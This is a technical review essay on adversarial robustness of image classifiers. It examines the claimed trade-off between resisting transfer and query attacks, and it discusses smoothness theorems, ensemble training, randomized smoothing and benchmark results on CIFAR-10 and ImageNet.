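| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 94% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

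The overall pattern matches Zimmer and Karame's prediction. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but reduces accuracy under query attack from 26% to 13% and clean accuracy by 12 points. Most of the gain against transfer attacks comes between learning rates of 0.004 and 0.001, where clean accuracy falls by only three points and accuracy under query attack by one.

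Zimmer and Karame's summary gives larger gains, of up to 64 percentage points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks. These come from groups of three networks, each trained on a third of the data, with their outputs averaged. Lowering the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.001 raised such a group's robustness to transfer attacks from 2% to 66%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased robustness to query attacks from 20% to 48% and clean accuracy from 75% to 92%.

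The single-network pattern also appears on ImageNet.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.002 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| 0.004 | 61% | 18% | 24% |
| 0.008 | 64% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.04 | 68% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 9% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 11% | 31% |

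Here a low learning rate hurts more than it helps. Going from 0.1 to 0.002 raises accuracy by 10 points under transfer attack but lowers it by 11 under query attack and 13 on unaltered images. At 0.001, accuracy on unaltered images is 22 points below its peak, and even accuracy under transfer attack is slightly lower than at 0.002.

### Is smoothness the cause?

Besides differing in smoothness, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 is less accurate than one trained at 0.1, and it may not have finished learning in the 200 passes through the data that Zimmer and Karame allowed. Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of the drop under query attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls from 95% to 26% under query attack, so it keeps 27% of its correct answers. If it had kept the same share at 0.0001, its accuracy under attack would have been 23%, but it was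 13%. Lower clean accuracy therefore explains only about three of the 13 points lost between the two learning rates. It also can't explain the drop on ImageNet, where the share of correct answers that survive the query attack falls from 49% at a learning rate of 0.1 to 26% at 0.001.

The middle of the CIFAR-10 table is less convincing. Zimmer and Karame tested the default settings four times, once in each set of experiments, and accuracy under query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Since results varied by eight points under nominally the same settings, the rise from 20% to 26% between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 could be noise, but the fall to 13% at the lowest rate is too large to be noise.

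In some groups of networks, raising the learning rate improved robustness to both transfer and query attacks. Zimmer and Karame split the CIFAR-10 training data among seven networks, giving each a similar mix of classes, and averaged the networks' outputs. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.004 increased clean accuracy from 65% to 81%, accuracy under transfer attack from 61% to 70% and accuracy under query attack from 20% to 38%. Five networks with a different architecture, MobileNetV2, trained on different mixes of classes, also improved on all three measures when the learning rate rose from 0.0002 to 0.004.

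A developer who started at the low end of either range would face no trade-off, because raising the learning rate from there improves everything. This doesn't refute the mechanism, since the seven networks did become less resistant to transfer. They kept 94% of their correct answers under transfer attack at the lowest rate and 86% at 0.004, but they scored higher at 0.004 because they had more correct answers to begin with. Beyond 0.004 the trade-off returns, and at 0.4 the networks score 17% under transfer attack and 48% under query attack.

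The other three settings are a better test because they should also change smoothness. Each row below changes one setting from its default for a single CIFAR-10 network. If the theory is right, smoother networks should do better under query attack and worse under transfer attack.

| Change | Predicted effect on the network | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
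| Batch size from 128 to 1,024 | Less smooth | 95% → 93% | 0% → 12% | 34% → 36% |
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 | Less smooth | 95% → 87% | 0% → 41% | 28% → 26% |
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.01 | Smoother | 95% → 79% | 0% → 11% | 28% → 16% |
| Momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 | Smoother | 95% → 84% | 0% → 4% | 29% → 17% |

The first two rows confirm the transfer half of the claim but not the query half. Cutting weight decay raised accuracy under transfer attack by 41 points and lowered accuracy under query attack by two, well within the spread between identical networks. In a group of seven networks all trained on the full dataset, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 27%, while accuracy under query attack fell only from 48% to 47%. If greater robustness to one attack necessarily meant less robustness to the other, a gain that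 large should have noticeably lowered accuracy under query attack. Zimmer and Karame themselves search for combinations of settings that resist both attacks.

The last two rows contradict the theory. More weight decay and more momentum should make a network smoother and so protect it against query attacks, yet accuracy under query attack fell by 12 points in each case. Accuracy under transfer attack rose when it should have stayed at zero. Zimmer and Karame measured curvature only for different learning rates, so these extreme settings may not have made the networks smoother. But then a developer can't rely on the settings to control smoothness, as the proposed defence requires.

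All four changes lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under transfer attack, whether they were expected to increase or decrease smoothness. This may be because all ten surrogates were trained with the default settings, so any large departure from those settings might make the target's gradients less similar to theirs. A learning rate of 0.4 did not raise accuracy under transfer attack, but it is only four times the default, whereas the lowest rate is a thousandth of the default. If less similar gradients explain the protection, it depends on the attacker not knowing how the target was trained, because an attacker who guessed the learning rate could train surrogates to match.

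## The claim that smoothness can protect against both

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved the theorem behind Zimmer and Karame's argument about transfer attacks, but drew almost the opposite conclusion from it. (This Yang is not the Yang who measured the distances between image classes.) They argue that attacks transfer less between models that are smooth and have dissimilar gradients. If they are right, a smoother network could resist both transfer and query attacks, and a developer wouldn't have to choose which to defend against.

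### An upper bound on transfer

The theorem deals with an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. The attack transfers if the surrogate F and the target G both classify the original picture correctly and both answer "dog" to the altered one. The probability of this has an upper bound:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} \;-\; \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) \;-\; \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

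| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The greatest distance the attacker may move the picture |
| ξ_F, ξ_G | Each model's average loss on unaltered pictures (not its error rate) |
| ℓ_min | The lowest loss that either model gives the label "dog" on an unaltered picture of something else |
| B | A cap on the length of both models' loss gradients |
| S̄ | The highest gradient similarity between the models at any input |
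| β | A cap on how fast either model's gradient changes, so a larger β means less smooth models |

The formula applies only if the denominator is positive. To derive it, suppose the attack works on both models. A model answers with the label that has the lowest loss, so on the altered picture each model's "dog" loss is no higher than its "cat" loss. On the original picture, the "dog" loss was at least ℓ_min. The attacker can lower it by at most εB through the slope and another ½βε² through curvature. The "cat" loss on the altered picture is therefore at least ℓ_min − εB − ½βε².

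The attacker has to raise the "cat" loss this much on both models with a single change to the picture. If the angle between the two "cat" gradients is φ, any change makes an angle of at least φ/2 with one of them. On that model, the slope raises the "cat" loss by at most εB cos(φ/2), and curvature again adds at most ½βε². The square root in the formula is this cosine, because cos(φ/2) = √((1 + cos φ)/2).

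So at least one of the models must have had a "cat" loss as large as the denominator before the attack. If a model's average loss is low, few pictures have a loss that high. With an average loss of 0.1 and a denominator of 2, the share of such pictures is at most 5%, because 5% of pictures with a loss of 2 would already account for the whole average. Adding the two models' shares gives the bound.

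Lowering β, B or S̄ increases the denominator and so lowers the bound, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend smooth models with dissimilar gradients. But the theorem gives no usable bound for most real networks, because ℓ_min depends on the worst picture. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a label's loss is −ln of the probability the model gives it, so if either model is ever 90% confident that a cat is a dog, ℓ_min is at most 0.11. The denominator is then negative for all but very weak attacks.

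Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often attacks transfer, which they simplify to C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest gradient similarity at any input. Smoother models have a larger C and a smaller k. Attacks must therefore transfer often between two smooth models with very similar gradients, and can transfer only rarely if the gradients are dissimilar. With less smooth models, the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises, so it is harder to tell from gradient similarity how often attacks transfer.

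This could reconcile the two papers. A smooth target may be easy to attack from a surrogate with similar gradients but hard from one with different gradients. But the lower bound is too weak to confirm this. Even if the attack always fools the surrogate and a correction term for the target is negligible, as Yang and colleagues roughly assume, the bound is below zero unless the lowest similarity exceeds 0.5. Zimmer and Karame measured median similarities of at most about 0.25.

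### Training an ensemble to share fewer weaknesses

Yang and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method for ensembles, which are groups of networks that answer together. If an attack on one member rarely fools the others, the ensemble should be harder to fool. For each pair of members, the method adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla \ell_F,\nabla \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\hat x \text{ near } x}\Big(\|\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\| + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\|\Big)$$

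The λ_a penalty is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. Without the absolute value, training would favour gradients that point in opposite directions, which would make the networks' predictions conflict. For the λ_b penalty, the method searches the neighbourhood of each training image for the point where the two gradients are longest, much as adversarial training searches for the point where the loss is highest.

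Yang and colleagues call the λ_b penalty a smoothness loss, but it measures slope, not curvature. They argue that shorter gradients tend to come with smaller weights, and smaller weights with lower curvature. But a fine ripple with a gentle slope would incur a smaller penalty than a steep straight line, even though the line has no curvature. Their experiment can therefore show that short, dissimilar gradients help, but it can't show that low curvature helps.

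The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three members. The transfer rate is the average share of attacks on one member that also fooled another, at a perturbation limit of about 10/255. The other columns give the whole ensemble's accuracy under a 50-step white-box attack. GAL is an earlier method that makes the members' gradients less similar. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples designed to give the members different weaknesses.

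| Ensemble training | Transfer rate between members | Robust accuracy at about 2.5/255 | Robust accuracy at about 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | – | – |
| GAL | 78% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 14% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Similarity penalty only | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, and slope penalty at the image itself | – | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full method | 23% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Dissimilar gradients alone did not help, as expected from the theorem. Penalizing slope only at the training image helped a little, and penalizing it across the neighbourhood helped much more.

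The comparison with DVERGE fits the theory less well. Attacks transferred less often between DVERGE's members, but the new method's ensemble was more robust, so low transfer can't fully explain its robustness. The slope penalty probably also made each member harder to fool with small changes. At 10/255 that protection was gone, and direct attacks fooled every member almost 100% of the time.

DVERGE did better against a single-step attack, with 63.8% accuracy at 5/255 compared with 44.2% for the new method. Increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowered DVERGE's accuracy by 53 points and the new method's by 29. On a smooth loss, one step should lower accuracy nearly as much as many steps do, so the smaller drop is some evidence that the new ensemble was smoother, though 29 points is still a large gap.

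Yang and colleagues also tested their ensemble against transfer attacks. They prepared adversarial images on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks, made 18 attempts per image, and counted an image as broken if any attempt succeeded. With perturbations limited to about 15/255, their ensemble kept over 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every other ensemble they compared kept less than 6%. A white-box attack with only a third of that limit cut their ensemble's accuracy to 15%, so much of its resistance to transfer depends on the attacker not knowing the network.

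The main experiments include no query attack, but a query attacker searches the same permitted images as a white-box attacker. Unless the 50-step attack missed many adversarial examples, the ensemble should resist query attacks on roughly half its images at 2.5/255. That is modest compared with adversarial training, whose best 18-layer networks keep 58% accuracy at 8/255.

### A less smooth target raises the bound

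Yang and colleagues use one β and one B for both models. Zimmer and Karame want to change the target alone, so they give each model its own curvature σ, gradient cap B and minimum loss m, and split the fraction in two:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F}{m_F-\varepsilon B_F(1+s)-\sigma_F\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\xi_G}{m_G-\varepsilon B_G(1+s)-\sigma_G\varepsilon^2}, \qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}$$

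The target's curvature σ_G appears only once, with a minus sign, in the denominator of the second fraction. If σ_G rises and everything else stays the same, that denominator shrinks and the bound rises. According to Proposition 1 in Zimmer and Karame, the bound instead falls as σ_G rises, which requires gradient similarity to fall enough to compensate.

Neither paper tests this with numbers, so this example uses invented ones. The attack radius is 0.5, both gradient caps are 1, both minimum losses are 3 and both average losses are 0.1. With a similarity of 0.25, s is 0.79. If both curvatures are 1, each denominator is 3 − 0.90 − 0.25 = 1.85, and the bound is 0.054 + 0.054 = 0.108. Raising the target's curvature to 4 lowers its denominator to 1.10.

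| Target's curvature | Highest gradient similarity | Bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.140 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.111 |

Lowering the similarity to zero reverses little of the increase. Even a similarity of −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions, leaves the bound above its starting value. In this example, a fall in similarity from 0.25 to 0 offsets a rise in curvature from 1 to only about 1.33. Other numbers could support Proposition 1, but Zimmer and Karame don't show that real networks have them. They also note that the target's gradient cap is related to its curvature. If a less smooth target has longer gradients, the bound rises further.

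Their similarity measurements don't fill this gap, because the bound depends on the highest similarity at any input, while they report the distribution of similarity over the test images. If the two networks had the same gradient on a single image, the highest similarity would be 1, and a fall in the median would not lower the bound.

Another step in the derivation uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The original theorem uses β, which caps curvature everywhere. Zimmer and Karame replace β with the highest curvature at real images because it is never greater than β. But a smaller curvature value reduces the theorem's upper bound, and reducing a valid upper bound can make it invalid. The proof must limit curvature along the whole path from the original image to the altered one, and the curvature at real images covers only the start of that path.

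None of this refutes their experiments, because raising or lowering a bound on the risk of transfer doesn't prove that the number of successful attacks changes. Networks trained at low learning rates did resist their transfer attacks better, and less similar gradients may well be the reason. But the theorem doesn't support the idea that a rougher loss protects a target.

### Smooth surrogates and smooth targets

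Zimmer and Karame cite Demontis and colleagues for the idea that attacks prepared on smooth surrogates are less likely to fool targets with more variable losses. The cited paper, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, illustrates the reverse, with an example prepared on the simpler surrogate fooling both the simple and the complex target. The drawing is only an illustration, but the paper also tested the surrogate and target roles separately.

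Demontis and colleagues also trained several other types of classifier to tell eights from nines, each in a weakly and a strongly regularized version with similar accuracy on unaltered digits. The strongly regularized versions were again harder to fool, and attacks crafted on them transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much training data. Tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

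Smoothness in a surrogate model can therefore help an attacker, while smoothness in the target model can help a defender. But regularization affects slope and curvature together, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of curvature.

Zhang and colleagues focused on surrogates and found that smoothness can help an attacker. When they trained surrogates with a penalty on gradient length, similar to the one in *TRS*, the success rate of transfer attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 8/255 rose from 79.9% to 96.0%. But smoothness wasn't enough by itself. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident in the correct class, also made surrogates smoother but made their gradients less similar to the target's. Attacks from one such surrogate succeeded only 47.5% of the time.

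Adversarially training the surrogate had mixed effects on transfer for the same reason. Training against small changes quickly made the surrogate smoother and barely reduced the similarity between its gradients and the target's, so attacks transferred better. Larger changes added little smoothness but kept reducing that similarity, so attacks began to transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the altered training images differ systematically from natural ones, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target does.

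A defender can choose the target model but not the attacker's surrogate. Making the target smoother may align its gradients better with those of typical surrogates, but it may also shorten them. Suppose a rough target has a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.05 with the surrogate's gradient, while a smooth target has a gradient of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.25. A small change of length ε along the surrogate's gradient then raises the rough target's loss by about 0.20ε and the smooth target's by only 0.125ε, even though the smooth target is better aligned. If the rough target's cosine were zero, the rough target would be safer.

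### Vulnerable models that resist each other's attacks

A model can resist transfer attacks completely and still be easy to fool. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examined the pessimistic hypothesis that if two accurate models are both vulnerable, attacks always transfer between them.

Some evidence suggests that accurate models are vulnerable to some of the same changes to their inputs because of the data they learn from. In one experiment, researchers shifted handwritten threes and sevens a fixed distance towards the average of the other class, without consulting any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, the type usually used for images. This would limit how much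 a developer can gain by making models' gradients dissimilar.

To show that the hypothesis isn't always true, they set two pixels at the centre of each image to values with opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A linear classifier can't use this clue, because either pixel alone is as likely to be positive in a three as in a seven. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values, and the product is always negative for a three and positive for a seven.

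Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two types of model. Afterwards, the usual small changes across the image still fooled the linear classifier, and changing whether the two signs matched still fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker who knew both weaknesses could fool both models at once by combining the two changes.

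The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real one behaves this way. But it shows that a model can resist transfer attacks without being robust, and it may be enough that the surrogate lacks the target's weaknesses. They warn that this protection fails if the attacker can steal a close copy of the target, for example by training a model on the target's answers to many queries. The attacker could then use the copy to find the target's weaknesses.

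### Where the two defences can conflict

The quadratic classifier in that example still has adversarial examples, but attacks on the linear surrogate fail to find them, so it resists one attacker but not another. No attack can succeed on an image that has no adversarial examples. The two defences can therefore conflict only over images that the target classifies correctly but would misclassify after some permitted change.

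The number of such images limits the size of any conflict. Accuracy under transfer attack and accuracy under query attack can't be lower than worst-case robust accuracy or higher than clean accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, and 40 of those have no adversarial example. The other 55 do have one, so one version of the model might misclassify most of them under transfer attack and another might do so under query attack. If 85 of the 95 had no adversarial example, only ten could be misclassified under attack, and neither kind of accuracy could vary by more than ten points.

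White-box attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero, so nearly every image it classifies correctly has an adversarial example. Zimmer and Karame found their trade-off by changing the learning rate in networks of this kind. Adversarial training reduces the number of images with adversarial examples, and in their comparison, adversarially trained networks were more robust to both attacks than their tuned networks.

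Measured white-box accuracy can overstate this worst-case figure. Demontis and colleagues note that an attack prepared on a smoother surrogate sometimes does more damage than a direct attack on the target, because the direct attack gets stuck. Guaranteeing a given accuracy under both attacks requires proving that the images still classified correctly have no adversarial examples.

In the invented example, such a proof shows that no attack can succeed on more than 5% of pictures. The target's gradient never exceeds 1, so moving a picture by 0.5 can raise its "cat" loss by at most 0.5 and lower the loss of any other label by at most 0.5. Every other label starts with a loss of at least 3, so an attacker can change the answer only if the picture's "cat" loss is already at least 2. Because the average loss is 0.1, at most 5% of pictures qualify. This limit covers white-box, query and transfer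 attacks, whether the target's curvature is 1 or 4. The transfer bound rose from 0.108 to 0.144 despite this limit.

Curvature doesn't matter in this calculation because the cap on the slope holds everywhere. If the developer knows the slope only at the original image, low curvature helps by keeping the slope from growing much nearby. Smoothness can then protect against both attacks, but only if the slope is also small compared with the margin. The straight line L(x) = 5x has no curvature, yet an attacker who increases x by 0.5 raises the loss by 2.5.

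### A guarantee from added noise

Randomized smoothing, which returns the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, can prove that the image has no adversarial examples within a certain distance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in every colour value, on the scale from 0 to 1. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is over one half, no change shorter than

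$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can replace it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to the point with a share p of the curve below it. If σ = 0.5 and the network answers "cat" for 90% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. At first, 90% of this Gaussian cloud lies in the region where the network answers "cat". As the cloud shifts, that share falls the most if the region has a flat edge perpendicular to the movement. In this worst case, the edge is 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, so the cloud must move a distance of 0.64 before the share of "cat" answers falls to 50% and another class can tie.

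The proof makes no assumption about the network, whose own output may change abruptly. Averaging that output over the noise produces a smooth function. With σ = 0.5, the probability of "cat" has a slope of at most 0.8 and a curvature of at most about 1.9 in any direction. Doubling the noise halves the limit on slope and quarters the limit on curvature. This kind of smoothness does protect against both attacks, because the guarantee covers every change within the radius, however the attacker finds it.

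But the radius is small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which allows each value to change by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves an image a total distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change only up to just under 3/255. To guarantee the full 8/255 with the same noise, the network would have to classify about 99.97% of noisy copies as "cat". The developer also has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and every classification requires running the network many times.

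Noise also tends to reduce clean accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 127 on the 0–255 scale, enough to hide most of the fine detail in a photograph, so the network has to recognize the cat without that detail. The size of the loss depends on the data. For two round, equally common clouds of points, the most accurate boundary is flat. Most noisy copies of a point fall on the same side of this boundary as the point, so smoothing loses no accuracy, and R equals the exact distance to the boundary.

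On a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, noise much wider than a stripe scatters the copies of an input almost equally between the two labels. The majority is then barely above one half, so the guaranteed distance R is almost zero and the right answer is very hard to identify from a sample. A developer could use less noise, but a smaller σ also shrinks the guarantee for a given majority. With σ = 0.25, a 90% majority guarantees a distance of only 0.32.

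## Experiments on resisting both attacks at once

Randomized smoothing guarantees protection against both transfer and query attacks, but only for small changes to the input. A developer might settle for a network that does well against both attacks in tests. Zimmer and Karame searched for such a network by tuning all four of their training settings together.

### A search over 100 configurations

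For each type of model, Zimmer and Karame used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It tried 20 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, built 20 new ones from the best of them, and continued for five generations, or 100 combinations in all. The search had two goals:

$$\max_{\mathcal H}\;\Big(\mathrm{CA},\;\; \min(\mathrm{RA_T},\,\mathrm{RA_Q})\Big)$$

Here 𝓗 is the combination of settings, CA is clean accuracy, and RA_T and RA_Q are accuracy under transfer and query attack. Only the lower of the two robustness scores counts, so a network with 60% accuracy under transfer attack and 10% under query attack scores 10, while one with 30% under both scores 30.

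Because the search has two goals, it produces a Pareto frontier instead of a single best configuration. From each frontier, Zimmer and Karame picked the most robust configuration whose clean accuracy was at most five points below their single-network baseline. This rule excluded some of the most robust models. A group of five networks, each trained on a fifth of the data, reached 55% under the weaker score during the search, but the version they picked has 44%.

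The table compares the default settings, with a learning rate of 0.1, with the tuned ones on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95% → 87% | 0% → 51% | 26% → 30% |
| Seven networks, each trained on all the data | 96% → 90% | 0% → 47% | 40% → 46% |
| Five networks, each trained on a fifth of the data | 89% → 87% | 45% → 62% | 45% → 44% |
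| Three networks, trained on different mixes of classes | 90% → 90% | 21% → 51% | 42% → 47% |

Tuning greatly raised accuracy under transfer attack and left accuracy under query attack roughly unchanged. The single network's accuracy under query attack rose from 26% to 30%, but this is within the range of 26% to 34% that the default settings gave in different runs. The single network also lost eight points of clean accuracy, while the group of three had no measurable loss.

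Zimmer and Karame report a smaller loss of clean accuracy for the single network, five points, because they use a different baseline. Their baseline is an average over all the settings they had tried one at a time, although the table's caption describes it as the default parameters. Some of those settings are ones no developer would choose, such as a weight decay so high that clean accuracy drops to 79%, and including them lowers the baseline from 95% to 92%. For the group of five networks, the same averaging turns a two-point loss of clean accuracy into a one-point gain.

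The single network's tuned settings don't fit the theory well. The learning rate is 0.129, slightly above the default, but the batch size is 1,024 instead of 128 and the weight decay is about a twenty-fourth of the default. The ratio of learning rate to batch size falls to about a sixth of its default, and the product of learning rate and weight decay to about an eighteenth. According to Zimmer and Karame's theory, both changes should make the network less smooth. Less smoothness would explain the network's resistance to transfer attacks, but it should also have made the network easier to fool with queries, which didn't happen.

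The best settings also vary widely between models. The batch size is 1,024 for the first two rows of the table and 32 for the last two, and the weight decay ranges from 0.0000026 to 0.005, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new model. The recommended configurations need as few as 41 passes through the data, compared with an average of 186 for the defaults, but this doesn't count the training runs needed to find those configurations. Picking the best of 100 noisy scores tends to exaggerate the chosen configuration's robustness unless the final test uses new images.

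### Adversarial training resists both attacks better

Zimmer and Karame also compare their tuned models with adversarial training, but their table gives only the differences. A positive number means that adversarial training did better. They report that it improves robustness by an average of 21 points over tuning, which matches the average of the eight robustness differences in the table. Adding the differences to the scores of any of the four tuned models gives adversarial training 86% clean accuracy, 69% under transfer attack and 68% under query attack.

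Compared with the tuned single network, adversarial training loses one point of clean accuracy and gains 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against query attacks. The paper's introduction suggests the opposite by describing the tuned configurations as more robust to both attacks than defences such as adversarial training. Tuning's real advantage is that it needs less compute, since adversarial training can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

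Tuning compares more favourably with JPEG compression, a defence that needs little compute. Compressing each image before classifying it removes fine detail and some of the attacker's changes. A single network defended this way scores 85% on clean images, 35% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. The tuned network scores 16 points higher under transfer attack and no lower on clean images or under query attack.

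The adversarially trained network resisted transfer attacks better than every tuned model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that smoothness helps transfer attackers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, so if smoothness were the main reason attacks transfer, adversarially trained networks should be among the easiest targets. Zimmer and Karame could reply that adversarial training also removes adversarial examples and changes the direction of the gradients, and that these effects outweigh the smoothness. Their claim might then still hold among ordinary networks, but smoothness would be a poor guide for choosing a defence.

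### Label smoothing and a misleading kind of robustness

An older experiment shows how much two apparently robust networks can differ under transfer attack. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with heavily smoothed labels. A cat picture normally has a label of 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, but with their smoothing factor of 0.9 it has 0.19 for "cat" and 0.09 for each of the other nine.

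These labels limit how far apart the network's scores can grow. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the score for "cat" rises further above the others. Smoothed labels make the loss lowest when the gap is ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, and a wider gap increases the loss. Fu and colleagues measured scores from about −5 to 15 in an ordinary network and from −0.08 to 0.7 in this one.

The label-smoothed network classified 94.7% of clean images correctly and 74.8% under a twenty-step white-box attack at 8/255, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. But its accuracy was lower against ten larger steps (64.0%) than against twenty smaller ones. More steps should help an attacker, so this suggested that the attack was getting stuck. An attack run from 20 varied starting points cut the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, while the adversarially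 trained network still classified 49.1% correctly. Label smoothing had masked the gradients without removing most of the adversarial examples.

A transfer attack could find them too, since it doesn't use the target's gradients. Fu and colleagues used an ordinary network to prepare attacks, then tested them on both defended networks.

| Attack prepared on an ordinary network | Label-smoothed target | Adversarially trained target |
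|---|---|---|
| Single step | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Multi-step | 8.2% | 85.2% |
| CW, which also tries to keep the change small | 9.2% | 85.2% |

For a third network, trained with TRADES, the paper reports 88.6% accuracy under the multi-step transfer attack, which is higher than the 84.9% clean accuracy it gives elsewhere. This inconsistency may arise because the two results come from different networks or sets of images, but an error of a few points would not explain the gap between 8% and 85%.

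The label-smoothed network seems to resist direct attacks and fails against transferred ones, which resembles Zimmer and Karame's trade-off. But Fu and colleagues smoothed the labels, and didn't measure curvature over the pixels or run a query attack. Zhang and colleagues found that label smoothing also makes networks smoother over the pixels. If that happened here, both networks were fairly smooth, and smoothness can't explain why one was so much easier to fool. The better explanation is that one network still had adversarial examples for almost every image and the other didn't.

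### Testing stronger defences on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and most of these tests use fairly simple defences. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran more than a dozen transfer and query attacks on ImageNet networks, including some of the strongest on RobustBench's list. They used 5,000 images and limited perturbations to 4/255.

Even basic adversarial training stopped most of the attacks. LGV, a transfer attack that builds many variants of its surrogate, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 in 90% of attempts and an adversarially trained one in 2.9%. The success rate of TREMBA, a hybrid attack that uses surrogates to guide its queries, fell from 90% to 3.6%. Djilani and colleagues then quadrupled the query limit for TREMBA and a second hybrid, but both still did far worse against the robust network than against the ordinary one.

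The network with the best white-box robustness in the table below also did best against every other attack shown. If resisting transfer attacks made a network weaker against query attacks, the robust networks with lower success rates for transfer attacks should instead have higher success rates for query attacks.

| Attack success rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
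| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 26.0% |
| LGV (transfer) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Square (query) | 20.6% | 16.1% | 15.1% | 8.7% |

The first three networks have only standard adversarial training, while Swin-L also has extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training disrupts many transfer attacks because it smooths the loss, but they didn't measure curvature to test this. Their explanation is the reverse of Zimmer and Karame's.

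The mixture of a robust and an ordinary network, one of the strongest entries, has higher clean accuracy than Swin-L alone, but it did worse against several transfer attacks than networks with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness, because it resembles the surrogates that most attackers use. If so, the mixture gains part of its clean accuracy by giving up some resistance to transfer attacks.

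The low success rates also depend on those surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6% for BASES, a hybrid attack that uses queries to reweight its surrogates, and from 0.5% to 8.2% for GHOST, a pure transfer attack. One possible explanation is that robust networks had gradients more similar to one another's than to those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered attack success by an average of 35 percentage points.

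All ten of Zimmer and Karame's surrogates were trained with default settings, so the 69% they report for adversarial training would probably be lower against robust surrogates. The tuned networks' scores also depend on the choice of surrogates.

In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks from Public Models*, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) try to resist attacks prepared on publicly available models, which are likely surrogates, while losing little clean accuracy. Such a defence doesn't necessarily protect against query attacks or attacks from a privately trained surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues' quadratic classifier resisted every attack from a linear surrogate but was still easy to fool, which shows why these three threats have to be tested separately.

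### Attackers who use both methods

Testing each attack separately isn't enough either, since an attacker can try both. Suya and colleagues tested a simple combination that first tried transferred images from four surrogates, then ran Square only where transfer had failed. The combination succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, whereas Square alone needed 2,317. The combination also beat a published hybrid attack, which averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time.

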